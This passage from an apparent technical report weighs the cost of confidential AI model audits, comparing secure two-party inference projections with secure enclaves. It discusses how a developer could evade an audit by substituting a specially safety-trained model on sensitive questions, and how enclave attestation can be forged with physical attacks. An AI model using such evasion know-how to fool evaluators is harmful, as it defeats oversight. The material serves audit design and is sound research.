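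An auditor could collect the known answers from the developer's public interface, using questions it doesn't mind revealing. Suppose the auditor mixes 100 of these questions with 900 secret ones. If the developer tampers with 30 of the 1,000 at random, there is about a 4% chance that none of the 30 is a check question. The 100 extra passes would cost about $900 at the earlier price of $9.06 each. The auditor has to see the individual results for the check questions, so this doesn't work in a protocol that reveals only the total score.

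Rounding can cause false alarms by making a few of an honest developer's answers differ from the public model's. If the auditor tolerates two mismatches, the chance of missing the same tampering rises to about 41%. Choosing questions on which the public model is confident should reduce false alarms, since rounding mostly changes answers that were nearly tied with another.

Spot checks are weakest against a substitute that differs from the product only on sensitive questions. A developer could enter a version with extra safety training that answers all other questions as the product does. To catch it, the auditor would have to include check questions as sensitive as the secret ones and send those through the public interface first.

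## Whether an audit of a frontier model is affordable

Any price for auditing a frontier model is an extrapolation from much smaller models. Testing a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,153 short passages cost roughly $50,000, while Das and colleagues put the biggest public models at about a trillion parameters by 2025. The largest dense model run under conventional cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, and then stopped growing. A system called FLUTE reached 70 billion, but it encrypts only part of the computation.

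Whether that price is affordable depends on the audit budget. The audit may also be too slow, since secure inference takes longer than running the model unencrypted. Even if the price and the delay are acceptable, another method might provide nearly the same secrecy for less.

Judging by three 2026 papers, current unencrypted evaluations normally cost a few hundred to a few thousand dollars per model in computing, before staff and legal costs. *Risky-Bench*, a safety test of AI agents, runs about 1,000 tasks per model and estimates the cost at $50 to $500 for each of seven models, although at the token prices it lists, the most expensive would cost about $1,050. *AgenticVBench* spent about $7,477 to run every combination of model and software three times on 100 video-editing tasks. *Beyond Final Scores*, which tests agents on long research and engineering tasks, reports averages from $3.90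 to $89.90 per task.

Slowness matters less in an audit than in a chatbot, because nobody is waiting for a reply. An audit can run a thousand times slower than normal and still be useful if the score arrives before the decision that depends on it, which probably means within weeks for a model awaiting release.

### From 13 billion parameters to 405 billion

Das and colleagues assume that each cost grows as a power of the number of parameters $P$:

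$$\text{cost} \propto P^{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, doubling the model's size doubles the time, traffic or key size. For Sigma's keys, the estimate is $\beta = 0.72$, so doubling the model's size increases key size by about 65%. The dataset has 256 measurements from 20 systems, and each system's projection uses only measurements from its own test conditions. Sigma has results for models from 124 million to 13 billion parameters, enough to fit $\beta$ directly. As a check, a curve fitted to the smaller models predicted the 13-billion-parameter result to within 7.7% on time, 2.5% on traffic and 5.3% on key size.

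Most systems have only one result for a large model. For those, Das and colleagues assumed that computing grows in proportion to $P$ and the traffic for activations in proportion to its square root. The projections for one forward pass are:

| System | Published | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma, online time | 23–38 s | 115 s | 384 s |
| Sigma, online traffic | 12–19 GB | 58 GB | 188 GB |
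| Sigma, keys | 255–419 GB | 1.4 TB | 4.9 TB |
| BumbleBee, time | 832 s | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| BumbleBee, traffic | 5.6 GB | 18 GB | 43 GB |
| PUMA (three servers), time | 164 s | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| NEXUS, time per item in a batch of 32 | 52 s | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |

The BumbleBee rows scale up the 832 seconds reported in the early preprint. The published version reports 478 seconds, which would give 1.3 hours at 70 billion parameters and 7.7 hours at 405 billion. Both versions used an eight-token prompt, while Sigma used 128 tokens, so the table understates the gap between the two systems.

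BumbleBee's projected traffic is probably too low. Activation traffic depends on the number of layers multiplied by their width, and large models have more layers as well as wider ones. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers of width 16,384, while LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of width 4,096. The larger model's activation traffic should therefore be 16 to 19 times as large, but the square-root rule gives less than 8 times.

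Sigma's projected keys also look too small. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 48 GB of the 255 GB key masks the weights and grows with their number. The other 207 GB is for the activations and similar steps, and grows with the number of layers times the width. Llama 2 13B has 1.96 times the weights and about 1.57 times the layers times width, which predicts a 419 GB key and matches the published figure. For a model shaped like Llama 3.1 405B, the same calculation gives 6.3 to 6.9 TB instead of 4.9 TB. A curve fitted mostly to small models underestimates this because the weight masks are a minor part of those models' keys but nearly half of the key at 405 billion parameters.

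Splitting the published running times in the same way gives nine or ten minutes per pass at 405 billion parameters, rather than 384 seconds. This estimate is based on only two models and is less reliable than the one for keys.

Das and colleagues treat their projections as order-of-magnitude estimates. The 405-billion-parameter model is 31 times larger than the largest one measured, and they warn that a power law doesn't account for memory limits. Sigma would exceed the memory of the test machines, which had 1 TB each, because a single pass at this size would need about 5 TB for its keys alone.

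### Five thousand short questions

Suppose an auditor has 5,000 questions of 128 tokens, each needing one forward pass. Using the projections as published, and the prices from the 7-billion-parameter bill, the cost at 405 billion parameters is:

| Item | Amount | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Keys sent to the auditor | 24.5 PB | $490,000 |
| Keys sent to the developer | 24.5 PB | $490,000 |
| Online traffic | 0.94 PB | $18,800 |
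| Two parties' machines | 22 days each | $3,800 |
| Dealer's machine | 27 days | $2,400 |
| **Total** | | **about $1.0 million** |

The estimate of the dealer's time assumes that key generation time is proportional to key size. With the larger keys estimated above, the total would be $1.3 to $1.4 million.

Under the published projections, auditing a model 58 times the size of a 7-billion-parameter model costs about $200 per item, 19 times as much as auditing the smaller model. This is far more than the unencrypted evaluations spend on computing.

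Twenty-two days would be acceptable for many audits, but finishing that fast requires the keys to arrive on time. Each party would have to receive them at about 100 Gbps for the whole three weeks. Over the 9.4 Gbps link in the Sigma tests, delivery would take eight months.

BumbleBee would take much longer. Based on the published time of 478 seconds, 5,000 eight-token prompts would take one pair of machines 4.4 years. If the time grows in proportion to prompt length, 128-token prompts would take 70 years and cost about $4.4 million in machine time. About 840 pairs of machines could finish in a month at the same total cost.

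Das and colleagues estimate that secure inference at 70 billion parameters is three to five orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference, which takes tens of milliseconds per token on a server with several graphics processors. For Sigma, part of this gap arises because its 115 seconds covers a 128-token prompt and was measured on one older graphics processor per party. When researchers ran Llama 2 7B both ways on the same hardware, secure inference was 62 times slower in one laboratory and 232 times slower in another. The online phase may therefore be hundreds rather than thousands of times slower for short questions with one-token answers.

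### When the model has to write its answer

Few current evaluations of frontier models need only one token of output. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and agents also write commands, read the results and continue.

*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents find figures in scanned financial records, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 generated an average of 16,100 tokens per attempt, including 5,100 reasoning tokens. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 34,400 and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 6,000. In *DISCERN* (2026), a test of scientific work, GLM-5.3 generated 9.76 million tokens over 203 tasks, and another model generated less than a tenth as many. In *NatureBench* (2026), where coding agents try to match published scientific results, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 179,300 output tokens per task.

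Each output token normally takes one decode step. By the line fitted earlier to Sigma's times, a one-token pass takes about 27% as long as a 128-token pass. If that holds at 405 billion parameters, a step takes about 100 seconds. Developers don't publish the sizes of most of these models, so the last column treats each one as a dense model of that size:

| Evaluation and model | Output tokens per attempt | Ordinary price | Secure decoding time |
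|---|---|---|---|
| *DISCERN*, lower-output model | 4,500 | up to $0.69 | 5 days |
| *TreasuryQA Bench*, GPT-6.1 Sol | 6,000 | $0.62 | 7 days |
| *TreasuryQA Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 | 16,100 | $1.56 | 19 days |
| *TreasuryQA Bench*, Gemini 4 Argon | 34,400 | $2.45 | 40 days |
| *DISCERN*, GLM-5.3 | 48,000 | $0.58 | 56 days |
| *Risky-Bench*, average | 50,000 | $0.05–0.50 | 58 days |
| *NatureBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 | 179,300 | $21.65 | 208 days |

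These times are for a single attempt. In the ordinary test, Claude Opus 5.5 took about seven minutes per attempt, including tool use, so secure decoding would take nearly 4,000 times as long.

More machines or larger batches would not shorten the wait, because the tokens in an answer have to be generated in order. Using a small public model to predict several tokens ahead could cut the 19 days to about a week, if it predicts as well as it did in the tests with Vicuna-7B. If the parties were in different cities, a 70-millisecond delay per round, with 38 to 60 rounds in each of 126 layers, would add six to nine minutes per token, or two to three months for the same answer.

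Even if the parties masked the weights once and reused the masks, which no published FSS system does at this scale, each token would still need about 1.44 GB of keys per party at 7 billion parameters, and 16 to 19 times as much at 405 billion. Delivering those keys to both parties costs about a dollar per token, whether the token is input or output.

Agents read far more than they write. In each attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 took in about 153,000 tokens of new text, besides 2.3 million that it reread from a cache. Together with its output, that comes to about $170,000 in keys for an attempt that normally costs $1.56. The real figure would be higher, because every new token must also attend to all the earlier ones. Judging by the key-size curve, each new token that follows 10,000 tokens of earlier text would need an extra 220 to 440 GB per party, or $9 to $18.

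### Hiding which experts a model uses

Many frontier models use a mixture of experts, so they need less computation than their size suggests. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Ideally, a secure version would also run only those few experts.

The choice of experts reveals something about the text. *CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that two experts in the tenth layer of DeepSeekMoE handled an unusually large share of tokens from mathematics tests but not from tests of verbal reasoning. A developer who saw the choices could learn what subject the auditor was testing. The simplest protection is to run every expert on every token and discard the unwanted results. In QWenMoE, which uses 4 of 60 experts, this multiplies the experts' computation by 15.

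*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects the expert under encryption and then runs only that one. Suppose three experts each have a single weight, 2, 5 and 7, and the token needs the second. The developer receives 0, 1 and 0 in encrypted form, computes 2 × 0 + 5 × 1 + 7 × 0, and gets an encrypted 5 without learning which expert it came from. It then multiplies this weight by the encrypted input. Multiplying two encrypted numbers is slower than multiplying an encrypted number by an ordinary one, but the developer does it for one expert instead of all of them.

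With this method, traffic stayed almost constant as the number of experts grew. On a Switch-Base model with 128 experts and 7 billion parameters, it took 12.1 minutes and sent 2.9 GB for eight tokens, while BumbleBee, running every expert, took 32.3 minutes and sent 19.1 GB. The paper's headline result is that a model 63 times larger took 15.2 times as long to run.

BumbleBee ran the dense model LLaMA-7B on eight tokens in 7.96 minutes, with the same number of processors and the same network speed as in the sparse model's test. The sparse model took about one and a half times as long, even though it has about as many parameters and uses only a small part of them for each token. The developer's machine still has to go through every expert's weights to make the selection. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that much of the saving from sparsity disappears.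 Shen and colleagues also chose only one expert per token, fewer than many current models use, and ran out of memory before they could test 256 experts.

Zhou and colleagues make every expert process the same number of tokens, so that the load reveals nothing. If a batch has 512 tokens and each goes to 6 of 64 experts, the average load is 48. They set the limit at twice the average, so each expert processes exactly 96. An expert with fewer tokens gets dummies, and one with more drops those about which the router was least confident. These are their averages per token, on a 3 Gbps link with 16 items per batch:

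| Model | Expert choice public | Every expert run | CryptoMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE, 16.4B | 50 s, 1.3 GB | 140 s, 9.2 GB | 46 s, 2.5 GB |
| QWenMoE, 14.3B | 38 s, 1.1 GB | 119 s, 7.6 GB | 34 s, 1.8 GB |
| OLMoE, 6.9B | 20 s, 0.6 GB | 59 s, 3.8 GB | 22 s, 1.3 GB |

Hiding the choice of experts adds little or no time on this network, partly because equal loads let the system pack several experts' tokens into one ciphertext. But it roughly doubles the traffic, and on a slower link with a 40-millisecond delay, it adds 40 to 70% to the time.

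Mixture-of-experts models cost less than dense models of the same total size, by a factor of about three in these tests. The saving depends on having many tokens to spread across the experts. A decode step for a single answer has only one token, so giving every expert an equal load of at least one token means running all of them. If each token uses 6 of 64 experts, the auditor would need at least 11 answers in progress before the average load reached one token per expert. Zhou and colleagues note that the method works poorly below 64 tokens.

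Dropping tokens also changes the model under test. Average accuracy fell by no more than half a point, which is within the sampling error of most audits. However, whether a token is dropped depends on the other tokens in the batch, so the model's answer to one question can depend on which other questions the auditor ran in the same batch. In an unencrypted trial on the 109-billion-parameter LLaMA4-Scout, the method kept 98.8% of the original accuracy. The secure version of a model that size needed more memory than the test machine had.

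### The same audit in an enclave

Secure enclaves are the main alternative to two-party secure inference. Both parties check the enclave's signed statement of which software it is running, then send the enclave their encrypted secrets. The model then runs normally inside the enclave.

Rajore and colleagues also timed the models in an enclave, alongside their secure two-party runs. Llama 2 7B took 0.0535 seconds per LAMBADA passage inside the enclave and 0.0530 outside it, a difference of 1%. The whole test would take under five minutes and require about 26 GB of traffic, nearly all of it to deliver the model. At the prices used for the other estimates, it would cost less than a dollar, compared with $46,700 for the two-party version. The overhead was larger for small models, reaching 18% for BERT-Base. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that enclaves on ordinary processors reduced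 throughput by less than 10% and increased response times by up to 20% for Llama 2 models. It calls enclaves the only pragmatic way to protect language model inference currently.

People have also used enclaves for audits with real secrets. An early trial involving the UK AI Safety Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the privacy-software nonprofit OpenMined had no secrets to protect, because it tested GPT-2 on questions from a public biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation ran in under two hours once everything was in place.

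In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first such test in which both sides kept secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate private set of prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

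The AILuminate test ran on one H100 GPU in Google's cloud. The two sides checked the enclave's signed statement, loaded the model and the encrypted prompts, and approved the code before anything ran. AVERI staff decrypted and graded the outputs. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. They don't report how many prompts they ran or what the test cost.

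This isn't yet a frontier-scale audit either, since Flash Lite fits on a single 80 GB card. Larger models need clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections between them, which Trask and colleagues list as the next step. Building those clusters is a hard engineering problem, but it doesn't require thousands of times more computing.

### What the extra money would buy

Using an enclave requires both parties to trust the company that made the chip, because anyone who obtains the chip's secret keys can forge its signed statements. Trask and colleagues say the guarantee holds unless the cloud provider and the hardware maker collude. In their test, the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model. Google's services signed and verified the enclave's statement, and some of Google's proprietary code was too difficult to replace with code that AVERI could inspect. AVERI knew about the uninspected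 code and accepted the arrangement, but an auditor who suspected Google of wanting the prompts would have had less reason to accept it.

Physical access is the other weakness. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built equipment for under $1,000 that reads a server's memory traffic, and used it to extract the keys that Intel's processors use to prove they are genuine. With those keys, they could pass NVIDIA's checks for a protected graphics processor while running the work without protection. The machines were fully updated, and Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the problem on existing processors. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system. Intel and AMD regard physical attacks as outside the protection they promise for their enclaves.

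In an audit, this matters most if the developer runs the machine, because the developer could show the auditor a valid-looking statement and still read every question. Hosting the enclave in a data centre that neither party controls removes the easiest opportunity to do this. Chuang and colleagues report that some enclave users have begun to check where a machine is, or accept only particular processors known to be in secure places.

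Secure two-party computation doesn't require trusting the chip maker, as enclaves do. *From Models to Services* found that cryptographic inference gave the strongest guarantees of any method it covered. Sigma's reliance on a dealer weakens those guarantees, and putting the dealer in an enclave would mean trusting the chip maker again. One advantage of enclaves is that their signed statement shows which program ran, whereas a semi-honest protocol assumes that the developer followed the rules.

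Whether the stronger protection is worth the money depends on how much damage a leak would do. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that an enclave would leak the questions. Paying $1 million to avoid that risk makes sense only if a leak would do more than $100 million of damage. If a leak only meant writing 5,000 new questions at $50 each, the loss would be $250,000, so the encryption would cost more than the leak even if the leak were certain to happen. The calculation changes for questions that are dangerous in themselves, such as classified material on biological weapons, or for an audit between governments that don't trust each other's hardware.

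### The argument against paying for it

Put together, the case that secure two-party audits of frontier models are unaffordable runs as follows:

1. A useful audit of a frontier model needs thousands of items, many of them with long answers.
2. Each secure pass through such a model takes minutes and uses terabytes of keys.
3. Nothing in sight will bring that cost down to a normal audit budget.
4. An enclave protects the same secrets for almost nothing.
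5. So auditors should not pay for two-party secure inference at this scale.

Auditors choose their own questions, and some important ones don't need thousands of items or long answers. A multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge needs one pass per item, and 900 items, which give a margin of ±3 points, would cost $180,000 at $200 each. Such a test does not measure the abilities that agent evaluations do, such as carrying out a cyberattack over many steps, because a model can know all the facts and still fail at the task, or succeed at the task without knowing them all.

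The premise that each pass takes minutes and terabytes of data rests on projections far beyond the measured range, so it could be wrong. But the breakdown of Sigma's keys suggests that the published figures are too low, and a trillion-parameter model would need even more of both. Sparse models may need a third of the work of dense ones. Even so, if the parties use Sigma to run every expert and hide which ones each token uses, the masks for a trillion weights take up 8 TB per party, however few of those weights each token uses. An agent test that misses its deadline by months would still miss it with a threefold saving.

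The argument is weakest in its claim that no cheaper way is in sight. Sending keys accounts for 98% of the $1.0 million, and placing a dealer machine beside each party would avoid almost all of that charge, as it would at 7 billion parameters. The 5,000-item audit would then cost about $27,000 at the same prices. Machines able to handle a 405-billion-parameter model would surely rent for more than the $0.001 per second assumed here, but even at twenty times that rate the total is about $190,000. These totals require the parties to mask the weights only once. Otherwise the developer must send 2.4 TB of masked weights per item, which adds about $240,000. Das and colleagues call the volume of keys a wall that protocol changes alone can't overcome, but the masks for the weights are a matter of protocol design, and the price of delivering keys depends on where the dealer is located.

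Nobody has built this arrangement, and it wouldn't help much with auditing agents, because their tokens would still come one at a time. Faster protocols probably won't solve that problem soon. Sigma appeared in 2024, and in 2026 Ma and colleagues made it 1.24 to 1.50 times faster on BERT and GPT models. If protocols became 1.5 times faster every two years, a thousandfold improvement would take about 34 years. Better engineering could therefore make short-answer audits affordable, but agent audits need a much larger advance.

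An enclave can do the same job as two-party secure inference unless the developer physically controls the machine or either side distrusts the chip maker. Running the enclave in a neutral data centre solves much of the first problem. Sigma only partly solves the second, because it relies on a trusted third party, the dealer. An auditor who will trust neither hardware nor a third party has to use something like BumbleBee, which costs about $4.4 million for 5,000 short questions and still relies on the developer to follow the protocol.
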